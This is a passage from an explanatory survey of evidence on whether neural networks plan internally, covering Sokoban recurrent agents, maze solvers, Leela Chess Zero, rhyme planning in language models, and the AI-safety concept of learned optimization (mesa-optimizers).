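which recovers every one-step probability under the agent's policy. The agent itself does no such calculation when it chooses. It multiplies stored numbers by rewards and adds them up, much as a single layer of a neural network does with any other features and weights.

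A successor representation learned only from real steps is therefore best described as a way of evaluating stored predictions. It is more flexible than a cached value, but it isn't decision-time planning, because it doesn't compute an action's consequences after seeing the current state. SR-Dyna adds background planning by replaying steps to update its table. SR-MB plans at decision time, but only by working out where its old policy would lead.

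A trained network with frozen weights might also have learned something like successor features, which would let it respond to new rewards in its input as quickly as a search would. Moving a wall just before the network chooses is a harder test, unless the network has already trained on many layouts.

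## Do gains from extra thinking time show that an agent plans?

Another way to test a frozen network is to give it more thinking time, meaning extra computation before it acts, while keeping the task, weights and observation the same. If the network then chooses better actions, the extra computation must have helped, and planning is an obvious explanation.

In the two-corridor task, the table agent looks up the same values, 9 and 3.6, however long it waits, so extra time can't improve its choice. The simulating agent needs four queries to its model to find both rewards. If it has to act after two, it may have found only the right-hand reward, worth 3.6, and so go right. With two more queries, the agent finds the reward of 10 and goes left. Ginsberg had drawn much the same contrast in the dispute over universal plans.

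A gain from extra thinking time rules out a fixed lookup, but we need further evidence to show that the network was planning, because it may have been doing something that is neither a lookup nor a search.

### A recurrent network that plays Sokoban

In the best-known example, *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) proposed judging planning by an agent's behaviour rather than its inner workings. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra thinking time.

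The *Deep Repeated ConvLSTM* (DRC) is a recurrent network whose memory forms a grid that matches the Sokoban board. It updates the memory for each square mainly from the squares around it. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each action, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run is called a *tick*. Because the memory persists between steps, the agent can continue unfinished work at the next step. It has no world model to query, and it learns through an ordinary model-free algorithm.

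After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new Sokoban levels. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and Weber and colleagues' agent, which uses a learned model, solved 84% in the same setup. The DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues tested the effect of extra thinking time by forcing trained DRC agents to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The agents' success on a harder set of levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory had no grid layout, did not improve. Guez and colleagues concluded that the DRC had "one of the essential properties of a planning algorithm".

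### What the agent did with the time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and studied what happened while it waited. Forcing it to wait six times at the start raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. Forcing it to wait more than 16 times helped slightly less.

The levels that needed the most waiting tended to have longer solutions. In levels that the agent solved only with extra time, its usual mistake without the waits was to greedily push its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could make the rest of the level impossible. In one level, it started with the wrong box and then blocked another box's route to its target. After six waits, it pushed the boxes in an order that left room for all of them.

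The researchers also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the directions of future box pushes from the agent's memory. The decoded plan grew longer and more accurate during the waits. Editing the memory to redirect a planned box push changed what the agent did about half the time. This rose to 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the three other directions worked, since the agent resists pushes that would obviously ruin the level.

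The agent also gave itself extra thinking time by sometimes walking in a circle, without touching a box, back to where it started. This version of Sokoban has no action for waiting, and every step carries a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on the medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps.

The researchers suspected that the agent was pacing in cycles to gain time for computation. Making it wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, they stopped the agent as it was about to begin a cycle and made it wait for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path it had originally taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps. They also retrained the agent with a waiting action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the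 penalty, the more the agent waited, but the total number of steps it spent waiting or pacing stayed about the same.

The decoded plan's F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong moves, also rose faster during cycles, by 0.96% per step compared with 0.60% at other times. This is weaker evidence than the waiting experiments. The researchers compared steps at the same point in an episode, but plans at the start of a cycle scored only 51%, against 68% elsewhere, and a worse plan has more room to improve.

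It is fairly clear, then, that the agent uses extra time to work on a plan. This does not show that it compares plans, because an agent that gradually repairs a single plan would also gain from waiting. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They tentatively concluded that the DRC does not do this, because they found no sign that it stored a value for each plan. The number of waits a level needed was also only weakly related to how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it.

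### Gains without a choice

Some networks gain from extra time on problems that involve no choice. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on 32-bit strings. For each position, the network had to report whether the number of ones so far was odd, so the input 1, 0, 0, 1 gives 1, 1, 1, 0. Networks trained with about ten iterations solved 25–35% of 40-bit strings when they ran for the same number of iterations. With more iterations, they solved over 90% of longer strings.

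The network settled the early bits first and then worked down the string, much as a person might. More time helped because longer sums take longer to compute. The network wasn't predicting the results of actions, because the task involves no actions.

The answers of these *deep thinking* networks often deteriorated if the networks ran for too long. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), Bansal, Emam and colleagues fixed this by showing the network the original problem again at every iteration and training it to improve on partly finished answers. The new networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97% of 512-bit ones, and those trained on 9×9 mazes solved about 97% of 59×59 mazes.

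Once such a network has found the answer, its internal state stays close to that answer. Bansal and colleagues replaced the state with zeros after 50 iterations, and the network solved the maze again. When they instead replaced it with the state from a different maze, the network returned to the solution of the maze it was being shown.

Solving a maze looks much more like planning than counting ones does. But in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) found that Bansal and colleagues' network gave the same output as a method called *dead-end filling* on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes. This method blocks off any square with only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the end, and repeats until no dead ends are left. In a maze without loops, the squares that remain are the route.

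Dead-end filling takes longer in a larger maze, so it benefits from extra iterations. But it never proposes or compares routes, and it can't choose between them. If a maze has a loop, it leaves both ways round the loop unfilled. The network made the same mistake, and running it for more than 30 iterations didn't help. *NeuralSolver* (2024) describes another recurrent maze solver that seems to work inwards from dead ends.

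The network doesn't behave exactly like dead-end filling. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 72% on small mazes where the start had more than one open neighbour, which dead-end filling can handle. Dead-end filling also can't prefer a short route to a long one, so it doesn't meet the standard of comparing options by their predicted outcomes, though one could argue that ruling out dead ends is a simple way of considering where each path leads.

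Extra time can also help for reasons other than planning. A recurrent agent usually starts an episode with a blank memory, and its first few actions may be poor because the memory has not yet reached the kind of state it was in for most of training. Waiting would fix this even in a reactive policy.

Random noise inside an agent has a similar effect. Suppose each time the table agent reads a stored value, the reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. After one reading of each value, the agent will wrongly go right about 22% of the time. If it waits and averages four readings of each, this falls to about 6%, even though the agent is still only looking up cached values.

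Noise can't explain the DRC's gain, since the agent sees the board exactly and its internal computation isn't random. It is harder to rule out that waiting helps only by giving the DRC's initially blank memory time to settle. The simpler recurrent network also started with a blank memory and gained nothing from waiting, which counts against this explanation, and settling wouldn't obviously help most on levels with long solutions. Bush and colleagues still thought some other mechanism might produce the gain, which is one reason they looked inside the network.

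### Planners that gain nothing

A planner can also fail to benefit from extra time. In the two-corridor task, the simulating agent has nothing left to discover after four queries, so more time does not help it. MuZero searches, but a larger search budget can lower its score if its model or value function is poor, as in Hamrick and colleagues' experiment.

Some planners do a fixed amount of work. TD-MPC2 stops after six rounds of sampling, so a pause before it acts makes no difference unless someone changes the program. A network without recurrence also does a fixed amount of work. Taufeeque and colleagues trained one on Sokoban and found that a probe could predict its box pushes 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The decoded plan improved through the network's early and middle layers. But the network has no memory, so it repeats the same computation each time it sees the same board,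 and waiting can't improve its choice. A thinking-time test would therefore show no gain whether or not the network plans. The probe result doesn't prove that it plans either, since it could hold a plan without comparing alternatives.

A learned planner can also fail despite extra thinking time. On levels where boxes had to travel along a zigzag path, a DRC adapted to larger boards solved every size up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, however long it waited. On one ordinary level, it succeeded with up to 16 waits and failed with 32 or more.

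The size of the gain isn't a good measure of how much an agent plans, either. The DRC's gain on medium-difficulty levels slowly shrank late in training, even though its performance was improving. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the agent got better at deciding when to think, so forced waits helped less.

### Language models that write before they answer

A reasoning model writes text before it answers, so it can think for longer by writing more. This differs from making the DRC wait, because the model reads its own text as it goes. Its input keeps changing, and the text can store intermediate results.

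Longer reasoning helps with some problems much more than others. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models, all now old, on questions that mostly depend on knowing facts. o4-mini wrote over eight times as much at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 improved by 3–5% on one benchmark when its reasoning effort rose from low to medium, but no further at high. For some models, including GPT-5 mini, longer reasoning led to more made-up answers. This isn't surprising, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't work it out.

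Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks as they reasoned for longer, but got worse on some tasks designed to expose problems. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point, then falls. Researchers disagree about the cause. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that the model's capacity for attention runs out, and contrasts this with the view that each step adds a risk of error.

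Part of the fall in accuracy with longer answers may occur because models write more about harder problems. Suppose a model solves 80 easy problems in 1,000 words each, and writes 5,000 words on each of 20 hard problems, getting half of them right. Its short answers are right 100% of the time and its long ones 50%, even if the extra thinking made no answer worse.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, found that accuracy in six reasoning models fell at larger thinking budgets because of which problems the models were still working on. On those problems, the models kept or improved their answers as they continued. Continuing still did some harm when one small model already had the right answer to a maths problem. It lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, with most of the loss on a few problems, but accuracy had little room to rise at those points.

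It is also unclear how much of the computation is in the text. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks gave two language models meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer, and didn't allow them to reason in words.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, with filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
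| Solving a system of equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |
| Adding two recalled numbers | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Finding a letter in a recalled name | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |

The dots contain no information, but the network does some computation at each one. The researchers could read intermediate results, such as the two numbers to be added, from the network's internal state at the dots. To test whether the model used this information, they replaced its stored state at the dots with the state from a similar problem. In the equations task, this changed the answer 35% of the time, and 6% of the time the model gave the other problem's answer.

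Filler and written reasoning seem to work differently. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each intermediate result appeared in its internal state just before the model wrote it down. With filler, the pattern looked more like the model's usual calculation for an immediate answer, spread over more positions.

Like the bit-string results, these gains don't show planning, because solving an equation doesn't require choosing between actions. Written reasoning can provide better evidence. If a model writes down where each of two moves would lead and then picks one, the text contains a comparison. An investigator can then change one of the predicted outcomes and see whether the model picks the other move. If it doesn't, the comparison may have had little to do with the choice.

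### A stronger test

A better thinking-time test would include a control delay of the same length in which the agent can't work on the problem. For example, an investigator could show the DRC a different level for six steps and then switch to the real one. If this helped as much as six steps with the real level, the gain couldn't come from working on the problem. The wrong level might leave a misleading plan in the agent's memory, so an empty board would be worth testing too. In both Sokoban studies, the agents always saw the real board during the forced waits.

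Experiments with language models already include controls like this. Brauer and colleagues found that filler before the question didn't help, which suggests that the models used filler after the question to work on it. But in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that filler still helped on a multiplication task when they prevented the model from reading the question at the filler positions, so that gain didn't come from working on the particular problem.

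The investigator should also vary how far ahead the agent needs to look. If an agent can look one room further with each tick, it should start choosing correctly after about 5 ticks when the two corridors are 5 rooms long, and after about 20 when they are 20 rooms long. A settling memory would take the same time in both cases. Depth has to vary separately from size, because counting ones also takes longer in a longer string, and dead-end filling takes longer in a bigger maze. A good test in Sokoban would use pairs of same-sized levels in which the same tempting first push is harmless in one level and fatal many moves later in the other. Extra time should mainly help with the second. The DRC's results point this way, since its levels were all the same size and waiting prevented greedy mistakes.

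Finally, the agent's plan should change before its action does. The investigator can decode the plan after each tick and check whether it switches from the bad push to the good one during the wait. Even if the plan does change first, that could be a coincidence, so the next step is to hold the old plan in place while the agent waits. If the change in plan causes the gain, the gain should disappear.

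Even this wouldn't distinguish an agent that compares plans from one that repairs a single plan. To show comparison, an investigator has to find at least two options competing inside the network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found such a case in the DRC in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which revises the account in the 2024 study. They built a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes appeared in the agent's memory at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections that let the routes inhibit each other, both stayed active.

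## What has been found inside networks that were never given a planner?

Waiting experiments can show that a network uses extra time well, but researchers have to look inside it to find out how. They can find three kinds of evidence, which differ in strength. The first is a *represented future*, such as activity from which a probe can read where the agent will go. The second is a *causal role* for that representation, meaning that editing it changes what the agent does. The third is a *comparison of alternatives*, in which the network represents several options and chooses between them by their predicted results.

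Finding a future state or output represented inside a network is, on its own, weak evidence that the network plans. The table agent in the two-corridor task always ends up in room A, so a probe could learn to predict room A from anything that identifies the start room. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a language model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, but counting in twos doesn't require planning.

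### Plans in a Sokoban network

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC, the recurrent Sokoban network from the waiting experiments, for 250 million steps. They then looked inside it for two facts about each square of the board:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never";
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both facts depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after each episode ended. Their probes were too small to solve Sokoban by themselves. For each square, a probe read the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores at the matching position in its memory, and used 160 weights to choose among the five possible answers.

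These probes did far better than probes that read the board instead of the network's memory. Letting a probe read the neighbouring positions as well hardly helped, so the network seems to store its predictions about a square at that square's own position. The decoded directions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with one missing.

The researchers then made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plan predicted the agent's later behaviour more accurately as the ticks went on. In individual levels, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several places at once.

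The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is only qualitative. In one example, the decoded plan first takes an appealing route that turns out to be blocked, then changes to a longer one. In another, the agent changes which box it will push to which target. Bush and colleagues call such examples suggestive. Their definition of planning includes evaluation, so this is the weakest part of their case.

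Their evidence for a causal role is much stronger. They built two sets of 200 levels, each with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the agent in one set and for a box in the other. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers edited the network's memory by adding the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short route and its vector for a direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

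| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as large as the probe vectors. Their success rates varied widely between sets, but the probe vectors clearly did better on average at every layer.

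The edit specified only the first direction of the long route. The agent worked out the rest, and in the published examples the decoded plan changed to match. This suggests that the edit changed a plan and not just the next move. It doesn't show that the agent compared the two routes, though, because an agent that could hold only one route at a time would also take the long one if something kept erasing the short one.

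Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies with more accurate decoded plans tended to solve more additional levels when given time to wait. We would expect this if the agent uses the extra time to improve its plans, but both measures could also have risen because the agent was getting better at Sokoban.

### How the Sokoban circuit builds and prunes routes

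Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a DRC builds its plans. They could read the plan directly from the network's memory, without probes. The memory has 96 channels, each a grid that matches the board. The researchers identified 59 of them as *path channels*, which hold future moves. For example, high activity at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square.

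Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. This lets the network plan to push one box rightward across a square and later push another box down across the same square. When the researchers stopped the path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

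The network extends a route with small sets of weights called *plan extension kernels*. In a "box right" channel, these weights spread activity from each square to the one on its right, where a box pushed right would end up. The weights therefore contain part of a world model, although nobody gave the network one. The weights that let a route turn a corner are weaker, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.

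Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, and the same kernels carry this activity back along the route. In one level, a route growing backward from the target went up at a junction, turned right and hit a wall. Negative activity then spread back to the junction and weakened the first choice. A route in the other direction replaced it and reached the box. When the researchers made the activity at the wall positive, the network instead formed a route straight through the wall.

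They repeated this edit in many other places where the network had been about to erase part of a route. The edit protected the route in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. This shows that the network drops a route because of where it leads, which is the quantitative evidence of evaluation that the earlier study lacked.

The network also chooses between complete routes, as in the level where one of two equally good routes suppressed the other. To find out what determines the choice, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They started the network with both routes drawn to within two squares of the target. The network chose the longer route, because that route's activity was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route had three squares left to draw and the shorter one had two, the network chose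 the shorter one.

The network represents two possible future routes, and its choice depends on which one reaches the target sooner and more strongly. It usually takes the shorter route because that one takes less time to draw. This is a comparison of alternatives, though a crude one, because the network doesn't seem to calculate the length or reward of each route.

The researchers also used their account to explain why the network failed on large zigzag levels, where activity faded along the long route. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend routes by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25×25.

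Four more networks, trained separately, had similar channels and kernels. However, all of these networks were DRCs playing Sokoban, and a DRC's grid-shaped memory suits this kind of route-drawing unusually well. The account also doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why a seemingly irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes the plan.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

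Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program that normally uses a neural network to guide a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network chooses a move after a single pass through 15 layers, yet reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

The network has no built-in search procedure, but it learned from the results of tree searches by an earlier model. The DRC is therefore a clearer case of a network that learned to look ahead without help from a planner.

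The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela could solve but a weaker version of it could not. Each puzzle has one best line of play. Its first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move. The researchers then looked for signs of the third move while Leela was choosing the first.

The researchers' main method was *activation patching*. They made a small change to a position that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced its activity at one square with the activity from the altered position. If this made Leela less likely to choose the right move, the original activity at that square was important to its choice.

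Replacing the activity in layer 10 at the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's landing square and the altered square, the most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head, a part of the network that moves information between squares, often moves it from the third move's square to the first move's. They blocked this by setting one of about 1.5 million similar numbers to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5.

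Other heads follow the legal moves of a particular piece. If the third move was a rook move, for instance, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land, which should hide the move's consequences from the rest of the network. This intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

Finally, a probe read the third move's landing square from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Together, these experiments show that Leela represents a future move and that the representation has a causal role, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

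In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the fifth move also affects Leela's choice in many puzzles. Probes could still detect the seventh move, though only weakly.

Cruz then looked for evidence that Leela compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if Leela compares the two lines by what happens later in them, and it is the best evidence so far of such a comparison inside a chess network.

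However, Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching, and two findings make it a serious possibility. Different heads mattered most depending on which moves landed on the same square and whether the line ended in checkmate. A general search procedure would be less likely to vary in this way. Neither study found a distinct causal role for the opponent's reply, which a planner would normally need to predict. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this may be because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles.

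### When look-ahead finds the right move and the network plays another

Even if a network looks ahead correctly, it may not act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move was Leela's top choice at some intermediate layer, but the full network chose a different one.

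Leela's look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and interfering with the representations of future moves still made the right first move less likely. But most of the solutions involved giving up a piece, and the last layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers altered the network's activity to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice of move, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had previously solved.

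Leela's training method favors the right moves in these puzzles. When the researchers ran the search that produces its training targets on them, an average of 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move.

In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's network estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move it chose. A program that used the same network to look one move ahead would therefore have ranked the right move above the one Leela chose. Leela's internal look-ahead influences its choice, but other learned preferences can outweigh it.

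### Do language models prepare for later words?

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. Probes can often predict later tokens from its activity at the current one. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two possible reasons. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. With *breadcrumbs*, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later.

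Ordinary training encourages pre-caching because it adjusts the computation at each position to improve predictions at later positions too. Wu and colleagues developed *myopic training*, which omits the adjustments for later positions, so the model learns to compute only what helps with the next token. If ordinary training produces much better models than myopic training, pre-caching must be important.

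The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position, a small network receives a random number x and a switch. The right answer is usually x, but when the switch is on, it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it does better to calculate one at each position in case it needs them later.

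The network learned to do this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time. Its error was 0.096 with ordinary training. With myopic training, its error was 1.10, hardly better than the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero.

In ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. A version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had a prediction error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use any information from earlier positions had an error of 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier computation therefore came from breadcrumbs. The benefit of pre-caching grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

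*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. This 2026 study trained simple predictors to read tokens up to five places further ahead from the activity of Gemma 2, a Google language model. The predictors relied more on features that helped Gemma 2 predict the next token than on features that seemed to be pre-cached.

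Pre-caching wouldn't show planning in any case, because a network can prepare for the future without having options to choose between, as the one in the artificial task does. Breadcrumbs are even weaker evidence of planning, because they can make later tokens predictable without the model preparing for them.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming poems are a better test, because a writer can choose a line's last word first and build the rest of the line around it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They approximated parts of the model with a more interpretable network made of *features*, each of which tends to respond to one concept.

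Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second line. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Editing the features at other positions had no effect on the last word.

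The researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time, and often changed the rest of the line to suit it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features also helped produce the earlier word "like".

The experiments show that the model represents a possible last word for the line in advance, and that this representation affects both the last word and the words leading up to it. It isn't clear that the model compares alternatives. Two candidate words were active at once, but the experiments don't show that the model predicted how good a line ending in each would be and used those predictions to choose between them.

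It is also unclear how often the model plans this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, although their method may have missed some. They say the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples come from these successful cases.

### Limited planning in other language models

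Hanna and Ameisen argue that a model should meet two conditions to count as planning. A representation of a later word has to cause the model to write that word, and also to write something that leads up to it. For example, a model may represent "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas". If it would have written "is" next whatever the capital was, the representation meets only the first condition.

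Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word the model has not yet written. The smallest models always chose "a". The model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it.

Removing the features for the planned word made models that had correctly chosen "an" less likely to do so. Making the features five times as strong helped models that had failed to choose "an" when it was correct. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", the more common word. This is good evidence that the represented word causally affects the choice of article, but the task only requires the model to look one word ahead.

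The same models did much less planning in couplets. The larger ones produced a rhyme more than half the time, and they often identified the rhyme in advance, but they seldom shaped the line to lead up to a particular word. These models are small by current standards, and planning improved with size in the simpler tests, so the result is weak evidence of what today's largest models do.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But when they used activation patching to test whether the models relied on the rhyme information at the line break, only Gemma-3-27B did.

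*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more positive results. In many models, its steering experiments changed the later rhyme or the answer to a question. The paper also describes planning circuits that resemble those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The two results may be compatible, because the information may be in a different place. Ma and Rui mention earlier steering experiments that located the planning site of most open models with up to 30 billion parameters at the last word of the first line, rather than at the line break. But changing the rhyme sound at the end of the first line would also affect a model that only looks back for a rhyme when it reaches the end of the second. To show that a model plans, an edit should change the words that lead up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

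## Does a policy trained with a model inherit planning?

A policy trained with a planner can inherit the planner's *conclusions*, which are the choices or values the planner computed. It can also acquire a *procedure*, a way of predicting and comparing outcomes that still works in situations the planner never considered. Leela's network learned from the results of tree searches and seems to look ahead by itself, but this doesn't establish that it inherited planning from those searches.

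Training usually gives a policy only the conclusions of planning as targets, so we need separate evidence that the policy has also learned a planning procedure. Similarly, a child can memorise that 17 × 6 is 102 without learning long multiplication, which would also let them work out 18 × 7.

### Optimized without optimizing

The best-known argument against inheritance comes from AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Planning algorithms meet this definition. A bottle cap holds water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because a person, not the cap, searched for a design that works.

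On this definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behaviour or origin. A long process of simulated trial and error optimized Dreamer's actor, but like the bottle cap, the actor may not be an optimizer itself. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that once training ends, a network's outputs depend only on what it now computes, not on the objective used in training.

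Training can also produce a network that does search, which "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a *mesa-optimizer*. The paper's main analogy is evolution. Evolution produced plants, which mostly follow heuristics that natural selection favoured, as well as humans, whose brains can search for ways to reach a goal. So we can't tell whether an organism searches just from knowing that it evolved.

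A simple model in the paper suggests when training will favour search. Suppose an environment has N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. It costs f(x) bits to build a network that can supply x bits of its own whenever it acts, and training spreads the rest evenly over the N situations. The optimization applied in each situation is then

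(P − f(x))/N + x.

Let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 100x. With 10 situations, a network that never searches gets 1,000/10 = 100 bits of tuning for each one. A network with x = 10 uses all 1,000 bits to learn to search and gets only 10 for each. With 1,000 situations, the network that never searches gets 1 bit for each, so the network that searches does better because it still gets 10.

Hubinger and colleagues admit that their model makes many questionable assumptions, but it gives a reason to look for learned search in chess. Chess has far too many positions for training to tune the response to each one. They thought an ordinary model-free network would plausibly have to do something like a tree search internally to play chess well, given realistic limits on computation. By contrast, a table that learns the right output for each input separately will never be an optimizer.

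### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski responds to this definition by dividing optimization into two kinds. A *selection* process can try many options, find out how good each one is and keep the best, while a *control* process gets only one attempt. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has to steer as it flies and can't start over. Such a missile may use a simple world model to track its target and still choose its course with a fixed formula, without comparing alternatives.

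Selection and control often occur together. A chess program selects among simulated moves to control a game in which every move counts. Conversely, researchers often use a search to design a controller. For example, they may train a neural network in a physics simulation and then use it to control a real robot. Much background planning works this way, with the training process selecting and the finished policy controlling.

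Hubinger and colleagues count only selection as optimization, but Demski doubts that this is right. Plants don't appear to represent a target and probably don't search, yet they achieve complicated goals in complicated environments. A controller that does no internal search could be just as effective, so a policy that doesn't plan isn't necessarily weak or harmless.

One commenter on the essay argues that people search only when they don't yet understand a problem well enough to control it. If a hot tub is too cold, you turn on the heater, and simulating a hundred sequences of "on" and "off" won't find a better action. On this view, a policy that no longer needs to search is better than a planner. The argument is reasonable for hot tubs but less convincing for chess, where the rules are perfectly known and search still helps.

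Another commenter describes a program that minimizes certain functions by calculating where their slope is zero. It finds the best option without trying any, which makes it awkward to define optimization as search. A planner could use a similar shortcut, so the absence of a list of candidate actions inside a network doesn't rule out planning.

One of the 2019 paper's five authors explained in a comment why the paper concentrated on selection. Given a very different input, a selector will still choose an output that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The commenter had low confidence in this argument, because a controller might also behave sensibly over a wide range of inputs. The five authors had looked for a purely behavioural distinction and had not found one.

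### Direct and amortised optimization

Some writers on AI safety draw a similar line between two ways of using computation. *Direct optimization* works out a solution for the situation at hand:

action = the a with the highest estimated value in s, found by searching after s is known.

*Amortised optimization* collects many situations together with good solutions, trains a function f to map one to the other, and then uses

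action = f(s).

The term "amortization" comes from spreading a large initial cost over many later uses. For example, a company with a model that scores answers could have its chatbot write a hundred answers to each question and send only the highest-scoring one. It could also use the scores to train the chatbot to write a good answer the first time. The second approach takes more computation at the start but much less per question.

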